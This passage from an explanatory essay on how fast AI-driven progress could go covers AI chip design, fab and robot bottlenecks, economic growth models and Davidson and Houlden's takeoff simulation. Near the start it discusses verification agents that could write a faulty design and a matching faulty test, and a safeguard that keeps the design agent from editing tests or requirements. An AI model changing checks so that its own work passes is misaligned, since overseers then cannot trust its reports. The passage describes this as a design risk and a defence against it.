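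Companies that sell design software report large gains too. Wang cites a Synopsys demonstration in which agents produced tested logic up to 50 times faster, and a Cadence testing process that went from five weeks to under a day. The companies chose these tasks, so the figures are weak evidence of how much sooner a complete chip would be ready.

Verification may be the hardest stage to hand over to AI agents. An agent that misunderstands the specification can write a faulty design and a test with the same misunderstanding, so the design will pass. Wang's solution is to prevent the agent that changes the design from changing the tests or the requirements. This slows the design work, but by less time than it would take to manufacture the chip again.

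### AI in commercial chips

AI has helped design mass-produced chips, mostly by improving small parts. Nvidia used an AI system, PrefixRL, to design arithmetic circuits, and TechPowerUp reports that Nvidia's H100 chip contains about 13,000 of them. One of these circuits was 25% smaller than the equivalent designed by conventional software. Google's AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU.

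The best evidence that a chip project can go much faster is Jalapeño, a chip for running language models that OpenAI (2026) and Broadcom unveiled in June. The companies went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, using OpenAI's models for parts of the work. By June, samples were running AI models in the laboratory, and the companies planned to start deploying the chip by the end of the year.

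Nine months is much less than the usual 18 months or more, but it's hard to tell how much of the saving came from AI. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom reuses a lot of circuitry from one custom chip to the next. OpenAI and Broadcom had also been working on chip designs for 18 months by October 2025, according to Maginative's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips*, and some of what they learned probably went into Jalapeño before the nine months began. OpenAI's summary describes the nine months as the time from "design to production", but they ended at tape-out, according to the full announcement.

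### How much sooner a chip would arrive

Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design, 12 months to get from tape-out to volume production, and 3 months to install. The first two figures are within the ranges above, and the third is an assumption. The chip would be in use after 39 months. If AI cut the design time almost to zero, the chip would be in use after about 15 months, about two years sooner. Jalapeño took nine months to design, so a similar project would finish about nine months sooner.

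After that, even a perfect AI designer couldn't bring the date much closer, though it could still speed up the digital part of making masks. Wang notes that Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys have made some mask calculations 40 to 60 times faster. If that saved two months, the total would fall to 13 months.

Wang's own scenarios, also hypothetical, are less extreme. In the most optimistic, AI makes logic design eight times faster and verification four times faster, with smaller gains in later stages. Engineers then have a thoroughly tested custom chip in half the time.

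AI might save several more months by preventing respins. A full respin needs new masks and another pass through the fab, which takes about five to eight months. With a 58% chance of a respin, the average delay is three to four and a half months. Halving that chance would save around two months on average. A company might therefore get its chip sooner by spending a few extra weeks on verification.

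Negele finds in *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* that companies could probably also shorten the physical stages that take a new chip from tape-out to mass production by spending more than currently makes economic sense. An AI company in a race might be willing to pay that much.

A shorter design stage doesn't necessarily make releases more frequent. Synopsys reports that AI chip companies now release a new chip every 12 months, rather than every 18 to 24. They can keep this pace even when a chip takes three years to develop, because different teams work on different generations at once. With faster design, each release would contain newer ideas, but the gap between releases might stay the same. Engineers might also use the time saved to attempt more complicated designs.

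The speed of a feedback loop depends on the total delay, though, because AI can't use a better chip to design the next one until the better chip arrives. At 15 months a round, the chip loop completes two rounds in three years, while a software loop with three-month training runs completes twelve.

### What a new design can gain on existing production lines

A fab can often start printing a new design within weeks, using the machines it already has. Replacing the chips already in use takes much longer. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would take about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist.

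A better chip design increases the total supply of compute gradually. Suppose existing chips provide 100 units of compute, and fabs make the same number of chips again over the next year. With the old design, the total rises to 200 units. With a design that is twice as fast, it rises to 300, which is only 50% more.

Much of the possible gain comes from using the silicon better. Jalapeño, for example, moves less data, so its circuits spend less time idle. Broadcom's chief executive says early samples cut the cost of running models by about half compared with a typical AI chip, according to HotHardware, but nobody outside the companies has published a test.

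Chips for running models are especially useful for producing AI research labour. If they halve the cost of running an automated researcher, a lab can run twice as many on the same budget. But OpenAI still relies heavily on Nvidia chips for training, so cheaper automated researchers wouldn't relieve a shortage of compute for experiments.

Fabs can also make better use of their equipment. Wang cites a 2026 industry analysis in which AI raised equipment throughput by 3% to 5% in selected applications. This might not increase a fab's total output, since the fab can't go faster than its slowest step.

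Larger gains in chip technology require new machines. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine patterns. If AI designs a better one, ASML has to build it and a fab has to install it before it can make better chips. Producing far more wafers also requires new fabs, which take years to build.

### Why the chip loop could outlast the software loop

Davidson and colleagues call this second feedback process the chip-technology loop. AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, factories make better chips, and those chips run more capable AI.

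They expect AI to take over this work later than software research. Chip specialists pass on much of their knowledge to apprentices outside the AI companies, so training data is even harder to get than for AI research. The tasks are also more varied, and researchers must test many ideas with physical experiments. A fab may need weeks to find out whether a new manufacturing step works.

In the historical data on chips that Davidson and colleagues use, each doubling of research inputs led to about five doublings in computation per dollar. Davidson's central estimate for software is 1.2 doublings. The hardware figure counts all research inputs, so the return to research labour alone must be lower, and it will fall further as chips approach physical limits. Davidson and colleagues still think this return is probably above 1.

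They estimate about a 65% chance that the chip-technology loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, compared with about 50% for the software loop and about 75% for the two loops together. They describe these numbers as very rough, and exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war.

The chip loop could approach a mathematical singularity only if the delays kept shrinking, as training time would have to in the software loop. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to help shorten them, for example by finding faster ways to build and refit fabs.

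Better chips could keep AI improving after software research runs into diminishing returns. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips could become about 100 times better using roughly today's technology, and a million times better before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. They think software has more room to improve, about 12 orders of magnitude, but a company could run short of good ideas or experiments long before that. New chips would help with both by allowing larger experiments and suiting different algorithms.

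In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly, and then its improvement slows. AI progress continues at a slower pace while companies make better chips and build more factories, and eventually becomes very fast again.

The chip-technology loop falls outside the strict definition of a software-only singularity because it increases the compute available to AI. But chip design could become very fast even while the stock of chips stayed the same. An AI company might finish designs for several generations of chips before a fab had delivered the first. The later designs would be riskier, since engineers normally learn from measuring real chips, but they would be ready when the fabs could make them.

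### Fabs, memory and electricity in 2026

Until new fabs are ready, AI companies can pay to have existing production lines switched to AI chips. Greenblatt and Mallen noted that TSMC's annual revenue was about $100 billion, so income from AI could justify switching lines long before it could justify building many more fabs. Once AI chips filled the most advanced lines, no more of them could be switched. By mid-2026, HotHardware described OpenAI as competing with the whole industry for supply.

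Advanced AI chips, including Jalapeño, also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit in the same package as the processor and supply it with data. A company that doubled its output of processors would need more of this memory, and memory makers would have to expand their own production lines to supply it. A better processor design can reduce how much data has to move, but it can't make up for a memory shortage.

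Electricity limits how many chips a data centre can run. When a site has no spare power, its owner can add compute only by switching to chips that do more per watt. If the new chips did twice as much per watt, the site could double its compute without a new power connection. OpenAI expects Jalapeño to do "substantially better" than existing chips on this measure, but had not published final figures when it announced the chip.

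The companies' own plans show how slowly chips are made and installed compared with the pace of software. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced an agreement to deploy 10 gigawatts of AI hardware between the second half of 2026 and the end of 2029. That hardware would draw roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. HotHardware reports that the next version of Jalapeño is due in 2028, even though the first took only nine months to design. If a software-only singularity began at the start of 2027 and lasted a year, OpenAI would still be installing this hardware two years after it ended.

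## Why the physical world would change more slowly

A hypothetical ten-year project has four years of desk work followed by six years of building and testing. If AI does the desk work a thousand times faster, the four years shrink to about a day and a half, but the project still takes just over six years. A tenfold speed-up gets most of that benefit, cutting the project to 6.4 years, and even instant desk work would save less than five months more. Halving the time for building and testing would save three years.

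A company with enough builders and laboratories could run a thousand such projects at once, and AI would make them cheap to plan, but none would finish before the sixth year. For a while, most of the designs produced in a software-only singularity could remain unbuilt.

### Where the time goes

Construction accounts for some of the six years. A new factory usually takes one to two years to build, according to *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025). Builders can go faster when speed matters enough to the owner. Tesla's factory in Shanghai, for example, took less than a year.

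Experiments on living things take as long as the biological processes they study. Moderna and US government scientists settled the design of their Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it on 18 December. Making doses, giving them to volunteers and waiting to see who caught the disease took most of the eleven months in between. Even this was exceptionally quick, because governments paid for production before the results came in.

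Machines may also be scarce. A company can run millions of copies of an AI system soon after training it, if it has the chips, but someone has to build each robot. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

Permits would also slow physical projects. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that environmental impact statements completed by US agencies between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years. Much of that time goes to paperwork, which AI could speed up for both agencies and applicants, but public consultations and lawsuits have their own timetables.

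Finally, people have to adopt what AI makes possible. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) cites a study in which 40% of firms had introduced general-purpose language models, but only 5% had succeeded with AI tools built for their own business.

### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives a more general account of these limits. An economist might ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker or one more acre. Amodei thinks people should similarly ask how much more intelligence would help with a task, and what limits the task once intelligence is plentiful.

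In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei lists five factors that limit how fast AI could change the world. The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals, for example, grow at a fixed rate. Some fields lack data, such as particle physics, which has many clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now. Human laws and habits slow change, and the laws of physics set limits that nobody can break.

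Amodei expects these factors to matter most at first. Given time, AI can find ways around some of them, for instance by designing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment. He also thinks clinical trials take so long partly because many drugs barely work. A drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial.

He guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about ten times. This is an informed judgement from a former biologist who now runs an AI company, with no formal model behind it. A tenfold speed-up is also far less than he expects in thinking itself, since he imagines millions of AI systems that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

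### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could also become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so that research can accelerate even if the broad ones barely improve.

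Suppose r is 2, as in the earlier example, so successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency take 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. Suppose also that the first doubling makes AI 20% more useful to the economy, the second 10%, the third 5% and the fourth 2.5%. The algorithms then improve faster with each doubling, but growth in AI's usefulness slows from an annual rate of about 20% to 14%, then 10%, then 7%.

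Under the paper's test, broad capabilities accelerate only if two numbers add up to more than 1. The first is the strength of the research loop, which is the exponent on A in the growth equation, or 1.5 in this example (with λ = 1). The second measures how the benefit to broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve, and it is −1 here because the benefit halves with each doubling. The sum is 0.5, so broad capabilities do not accelerate in this example.

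Cunningham and colleagues find this pattern plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while AI may lack the data to learn other kinds of work. They also admit that this division is too simple. Like algorithms, mathematics and much of programming are easy to check, so a "narrow" acceleration would probably include them and have real but very uneven effects on the economy. Skills might eventually transfer to work that is harder to check.

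The data problem could be worse for physical work. Transformer reports that Tom Davidson expects AI to discover a learning method that works across many subjects, after which a few examples from the physical world might be enough. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, so such efficient learning is possible. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to need an enormous number of recorded examples from human experts in every field. Today's AI can't generate the missing examples because it doesn't model messy physical environments accurately enough. If Patel is right, AI could be superhuman at AI research for years while it learns physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing one at a time.

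### If AI could do all remote work

In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett estimates how much the US economy would grow if AI could do everything that people can do from home on a computer. He had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks in a government database of occupations, and it classified 34% of them as remote.

The effect on output depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution between remote and physical work, the same measure discussed earlier for labour and compute. If it is above 1, abundant remote work can make up for a shortage of physical work, but if it is below 1, the amount of physical work caps output.

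Barnett's pessimistic value for the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, which economists often use for food and other goods because they are poor substitutes for each other. His optimistic value is 10. In both cases, AI multiplies the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000, and about half of the people it displaces move to physical jobs. Output doubles in the pessimistic case, which would mean annual growth of over 7% if spread over a decade. In the optimistic case, output grows more than tenfold, which would mean over 25% a year over the same period.

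Barnett considers the optimistic case more likely, largely because of evidence from the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to working from home in 2020, yet output fell by only 9.2% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and some of that fall came from people leaving work altogether. Fitting the model to such data gives an elasticity of 12.9, though he warns against trusting the exact number.

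Another explanation he gives is that the share of tasks that can be done remotely is much higher than his figure of 34%. He argues that automation would have a very large effect either way, but this explanation doesn't support a tenfold increase. If 60% of tasks were remote and the elasticity was 0.5, unlimited remote work would raise output 2.5-fold, or a little over fourfold once half of the displaced workers had moved. The pandemic also left most farms, power stations and warehouses running, so it was a weak test of whether remote work can replace physical work.

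*Comment on Barnett (2025)* points to another assumption, that the tasks AI can automate are mostly the remote ones. AI may turn out to be bad at some remote tasks, and machines already do some physical ones.

### Kording and Marinescu's two sectors

Kording and Marinescu, a neuroscientist and an economist, divide the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. The physical sector covers all work that someone has to do in person, including surgery and classroom teaching. Each sector uses labour and its own kind of capital, and the economy needs the output of both.

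Kording uses a pile of books as an example to explain the idea to Penn Today. A more intelligent person might restack the books somewhat faster, but moving them by hand still takes a minimum amount of time. Similarly, a better controller can help a car factory waste less material, but the machines have a maximum speed.

The model uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.6 between the intelligence and physical sectors. If physical capital and the number of workers stay fixed, output rises towards a ceiling, however quickly AI grows. In one simulation, the amount of AI doubles every six months, and AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years. Wages rise quickly at first and then level off. If AI takes over the tasks without becoming more abundant, wages usually rise and then fall, because displaced workers crowd into physical jobs.

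The ceiling follows from the low elasticity, which nobody has measured for these two sectors. Kording and Marinescu took the value of 0.6 from studies of labour and capital in US manufacturing, and chose some of the other values to illustrate a rise and fall in wages. If the elasticity is raised to 1.33, the ceiling disappears.

The historical evidence for slow physical change is more persuasive. Computers and communications technology added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, even though computing power was doubling about every two years. But those computers couldn't do most tasks that require intelligence without people, so the comparison may understate what AI can do.

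Kording and Marinescu also deliberately keep the physical side of their model fixed, which they justify with growth rates. The US capital stock grows by about 3% a year and the labour force by less than 1%, while the cost of a given AI task halves about every six months. Robots get cheaper too, but much more slowly. After adjusting for inflation, the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving about every 13 years.

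### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) divides production into many essential tasks instead of two sectors. It calls these tasks "weak links" because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. If AI makes every task but one infinitely productive, the remaining task still determines how much the economy can produce. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly, while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

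Their simplest calculation gives the gain from making some tasks infinitely productive:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP (total economic output) that now goes to those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so with σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2%. If all cognitive work became infinitely productive, output would rise by 18%, using Jones and Tonetti's assumed share of one third and their preferred σ of 0.3. With the same share, the gain would be 50% at σ = 0.5, output would more than triple at σ = 0.75, and it would be infinite at σ = 1.

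The formula also helps explain why Barnett's estimate is higher. His pessimistic case has almost the same share of tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, so unlimited remote work raises output by about half. If half of the displaced workers move into physical jobs, output reaches about 1.9 times its original level, close to the doubling he estimates. Jones and Tonetti, who estimate 18%, keep everyone else's work unchanged and assume that tasks are harder to substitute.

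Their full model, based on US history since 1950, lets automation spread to more tasks over time, including research. In that period, machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, 87% of business productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. On this account, AI's main benefit would come from the new tasks it takes over.

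If the past pattern continues, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth reaches nearly 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. As with the growth equation for software, an infinite result is a sign that the model is no longer realistic. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

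These results are preliminary and have changed between versions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes a version in which output was just 4% higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) quotes one in which annual growth reached 13% by 2040 in the fastest case. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

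The historical estimates are also fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a method they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their estimate of the gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year.

| Model | What AI takes over | Elasticity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
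| Barnett, pessimistic | 34% of tasks | 0.5 | Output doubles |
| Barnett, optimistic | 34% of tasks | 10 | Output grows more than tenfold |
| Kording and Marinescu | All intelligence tasks, with physical inputs fixed | 0.6 | Output rises to a ceiling |
| Jones and Tonetti, one-off gain | Tasks worth a third of GDP | 0.3 | Output rises by 18% |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pace | More tasks each year | 0.3 | Growth of nearly 10% a year by 2040 |

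Most of these results compare the economy before and after automation and don't include the time it takes to build anything. Only Jones and Tonetti's full model predicts how growth would change year by year, and its dates depend on how fast machines improve at physical tasks as well as digital ones.

Weak links delay the benefits of AI more than the dangers because, as Jones points out, someone who wants to do damage has to break only one link. An AI that was superhuman only at programming might do little for economic growth but still help a criminal attack the financial system.

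### Delays inside digital work

Suppose AI lets a software company write three times as much code, but the company can review and test only 1.5 times as much. Its releases can then grow by at most half, even though it has nothing physical to build.

Developers also have to decide what to build and persuade people to use it. So part of the delay that people blame on the physical world would remain in an economy that ran entirely on computers.

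In the studies Kording and Marinescu cite, AI raised productivity by 15% to 56% in particular jobs but had much smaller effects across the wider economy. Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, and the average saving across the whole US workforce was 1.4% in late 2024. Both figures are from before most workers had agents that could finish long tasks, so they are poor evidence about current systems. But even Noahpinion, which considers superintelligence to have already arrived, says that most people still commute, sit at a computer and scroll on their phones much as before.

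### Ways to speed up physical work

A fast-moving AI industry would have strong reasons to shorten these delays. Suppose the six years of building and testing in the ten-year project consist of three two-year rounds. If AI can simulate one round well enough to skip it, the project takes four years instead of six, without anyone building faster.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold shows that simulation can replace a lot of laboratory work. It predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists often spent months or years working out by experiment. But it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that people had measured. Where no such measurements exist, AI would first have to run the experiments. Researchers also can't tell from a protein's predicted shape whether a drug is safe to give to patients.

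AI could also improve physical work without any new equipment, by telling people what to do. Davidson and Hadshar imagine workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones so that AI can watch and give each of them specific advice. It could reorganise factories and coordinate thousands of people on a complicated project. AI-directed human labour is the first stage of what they call an "industrial explosion", in which physical production feeds back into itself as AI research would in the software loop.

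### The industrial explosion, stage by stage

In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI directing human workers could increase physical output about tenfold. They assume individual workers would become twice as productive, matching today's best manual workers. Better-run organisations would triple output, because the best firms are about three times as productive as the average one. Office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again.

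Multiplying these factors assumes that ten times as much effective labour produces ten times as much output. Kording and Marinescu would object that even better-directed people can only do so much with the same machines, and a factory whose machines already run all day has little to gain. However, a commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* relays an argument that Davidson and Hadshar underestimate how much better the very best workers are than the rest, which would make the gain larger. Even a much smaller increase would matter, because this stage could begin as soon as AI was good enough and people agreed to take its advice.

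In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. A group of factories must together be able to make all the machines they contain, but no single robot has to copy itself.

Davidson and Hadshar base one of their two estimates of how long it would take to double the number of robots on US manufacturing. In 2022, US manufacturers produced value equal to about half that of their physical capital, so they could in principle reproduce that capital in two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

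The other estimate of how quickly robots could double in number starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. Working day and night at twice the normal pace, it might do $240,000 worth of labour a year and pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would mean building new factories in weeks. Allowing for construction time raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it to about one year.

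Davidson and Hadshar estimate in their main text that the first doubling would take about a year, but their appendix ends with "a few years", so the uncertainty is at least a factor of two or three. For comparison, the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each at times doubled about every two years.

Robots should also become cheaper to make as companies make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar find that costs in related industries usually halve after production has doubled between one and five times. For the whole economy, the figure is three doublings. When robots cost half as much, their number can grow twice as fast. The table shows how long it would take to multiply the number of robots by about 1,000, which is ten doublings.

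| First doubling | Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 2 years |
| 1 year | 3 | 4.4 years |
| 1 year | 5 | 5.8 years |
| 3 years | 3 | 13 years |
| 6 years (the recent pace) | Growth never speeds up | 60 years |

Companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when Davidson and Hadshar wrote, so ten doublings would bring the total to around 100 million, still far fewer than the world's human workers. Existing factories could help at first by switching from other products to robots.

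The evidence on robot prices is mixed. Kording and Marinescu report a very slow fall in industrial robot prices, but Davidson and Hadshar cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs had recently fallen by 40% in a year. The difference may be because newer kinds of robot have more room to get cheaper. Kording and Marinescu note that prices of physical goods often fall quickly at first and then more slowly. If humanoid robot prices follow this pattern, the later doublings would take longer than the table suggests.

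In the third stage, tiny machines build things from the molecular level up. Smaller things can usually reproduce faster, so Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how fast such machines could multiply. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks, which suggests that physical production might eventually double in days or weeks. A reader objected that evolution probably hasn't found the fastest possible design, so machines might do better. That is possible, but nobody has built a machine that can reproduce itself from raw materials, let alone one that can also build everything else in a modern economy.

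Shortages could also interrupt any of this. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that a lack of raw materials would stop it, because people have always found substitutes or new supplies. They expect energy to set the final limit. They are less sure about the factories and infrastructure that robots need. If one essential kind of equipment stayed slow to build, it would hold up the rest.

### Months, years or decades

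The lag would be shortest where AI can use existing equipment. A better delivery route or way to run an assembly line needs only new instructions, and could spread within months of AI discovering it. New medicines and materials would take longer because they need physical tests. The length of the delay depends more on how many tests have to happen one after another than on the total number.

For changes that require new machines, the lag depends mainly on how long the first few doublings of robots and factories take. If the first doubling takes one year, large physical changes could follow the software by about five years, but if it takes three, they would take more than a decade. Faster thinking does little to shorten this lag unless it reduces the time needed to build a factory or the number of factories needed.

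The lag could last for decades if some essential tasks always needed people, or if people chose to keep doing them. Voters might not accept robot builders, and regulators might insist on testing each new drug for years. But Davidson and Hadshar expect rival countries to compete for the military power that robot factories would bring. A government that feared falling behind could grant a factory permit in weeks when it would normally take years.

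## How fast such a takeoff could go and what people would see

Slow factories and drug trials wouldn't hold back a company whose AI systems were improving their own software. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how fast that improvement could go, using a simulation that anyone can rerun online with different numbers.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

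The simulation begins on the day AI takes over all of a company's AI research. The company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally capable but think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. It gets no additional chips, and nobody pauses the work to check that the new systems are safe or legal.

Davidson and Houlden use the growth equation to calculate how long each doubling of software takes. They estimate that software had recently been doubling every three months. This is faster than most estimates of training efficiency because Davidson and Houlden also include fine-tuning and scaffolding, and give extra credit when systems become more capable. If the new labour makes research eight times as fast, the first doubling takes about 11 days.

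They also add a ceiling, since software can't improve forever. Each doubling reduces r, the returns to software research, by the same amount until it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, their middle value, it falls below 1 after a sixth of those doublings. Progress accelerates up to that point and then slows.

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

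| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Number of times research speed doubles when the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A "year of progress" here means a year of total AI progress at the 2020 to 2024 pace. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software and half to compute, so software alone must advance by six years at its usual pace to equal three years of total progress.

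| Progress | Chance of it happening within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

OpenAI took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the model behind the first ChatGPT, and another three to get from there to its reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden expect progress roughly equal to one of those steps in a single year, starting from AI that already matches human experts at AI research. They warn against taking more than one significant figure of their results seriously.

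### Which inputs matter most

To make three years of progress in one, software has to improve at least six times as fast as before, on average. Given the range Davidson and Houlden chose for the initial speed-up, it is that large in 60% of runs. If the pace then stayed constant, 60% of runs would make three years of progress in one. In the full simulation, 57% do. The feedback loop hardly affects this result because the runs that accelerate roughly cancel out the runs that slow down.

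The loop matters more for shorter and more extreme bursts. At a constant pace, about 21% of runs would fit three years of progress into four months, compared with 41% in the simulation, which includes the loop. Ten years of progress in one year requires a twentyfold speed-up and a ceiling at least ten years of progress away. About 10% of runs would meet both conditions at a constant pace, and 18% do with the loop.

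The headline figure depends mainly on how much 900 times the labour would speed up research, and there is little evidence about that. In a survey, five AI researchers' guesses about the total effect implied that software progress would be about 10 times as fast, but their separate guesses for each kind of improvement implied 28 times. A calculation with the growth equation gave 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a central estimate of 8 times, lower than all three of these figures, because weaker AI systems would probably have made some of the easiest improvements already.

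They also assume that more labour can always speed up research, even on the same chips. But if the substitution parameter (ρ) is −0.4, as in the earlier discussion of bottlenecks, even unlimited labour could make research only 5.7 times as fast, so an initial speed-up of 8 would be impossible.

Estimating the ceiling involves even more guesswork. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 operations, while a human brain does about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. This suggests that training could become about four orders of magnitude more efficient before it matched the brain. They widen this estimate to between two and six. They also list ways to learn more efficiently than the brain, such as studying far more material than a person could read in a lifetime, or using algorithms that aren't limited by the size of a skull. Multiplying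 their guesses for these gives another 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They cut the upper figure to 10, partly because they may have counted some gains twice. For comparison, the largest improvement they could find in the historical data was a hundredfold over three years.

In one variant of the simulation, the company uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs, and the results barely change. In another, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before it can do all of the work, which is closer to what METR found at Anthropic. The chance of ten years' progress in one year then rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden think the increase comes from the more favourable values they used for r and the ceiling, so it doesn't mean that a gradual start makes a takeoff faster.

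### From AI research to mathematics, software and industry

In a software-led takeoff, the first changes would happen inside an AI company. Its systems would run most of the experiments and later choose them too, and the time between better models would shrink. OpenAI's spending on its own agents suggests what the early stages might look like. Dwarkesh Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, the 10% of OpenAI researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000.

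Patel's essay is about which work AI will take over first. Until recently he expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but he now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects AI to match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Progress in mathematics did a lot to change his mind. In 2023, language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI reported that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. These problems are "well-scoped", meaning that someone has already stated the question and can recognise a correct answer.

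Toby Ord objects that mathematics is more than proof, and that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He also thinks these skills matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand mathematics, and most individual conjectures matter only because they lead to new theories. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training method works, and deep learning has made most of its progress without much new theory.

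An AI system that persistently combined ideas from neighbouring fields might have found the transformer before researchers invented it in 2017. Many researchers already knew that attention, its central mechanism, helped models handle long sequences and made training easier to run in parallel. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes someone could have put the pieces together two years earlier.

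The comparison is weakest on how much work it takes to check an answer. A computer can check a formal proof with little compute, but small tests might have missed the value of the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Patel's argument works best for improvements that show up in small, quick experiments. The example also relies on hindsight, since nobody in 2015 knew which of many possible combinations would matter.

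Mathematics has changed before AI research, although a simple account of the takeoff would have AI research change first. Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, from late November 2026, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof was originally 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, and Anthropic used Claude to shorten it to 76,000.

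Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes demonstrations in which AI completed programming projects that would take people months or years, without especially elaborate scaffolding. In every project, it was easy to tell whether the program worked. Commercial software also has to do what customers want, which takes longer to find out.

Cyber operations could also change quickly, because attackers can use a new method as soon as AI discovers it, while defenders have to update millions of machines. In early December 2026, US security agencies issued a joint statement about recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. They and eight large technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged a rapid switch to encryption that could withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz thought it was too early to explain exactly what had happened, but he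 took the episode as a reminder that AI would gain abilities nobody had planned for.

Physical industry would change last, because new factories and robots take years to build.

### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gives dates for such a takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors run the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's post on Astral Codex Ten, summarises the scenario. In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at programming in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level around the middle of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

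In this scenario, the US government takes notice in early 2027, possibly because it sees what AI could do in cyberwarfare, and starts treating AI companies more like defence contractors. China notices at about the same time and steals the leading American model, which leads to an arms race. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the one in this scenario.

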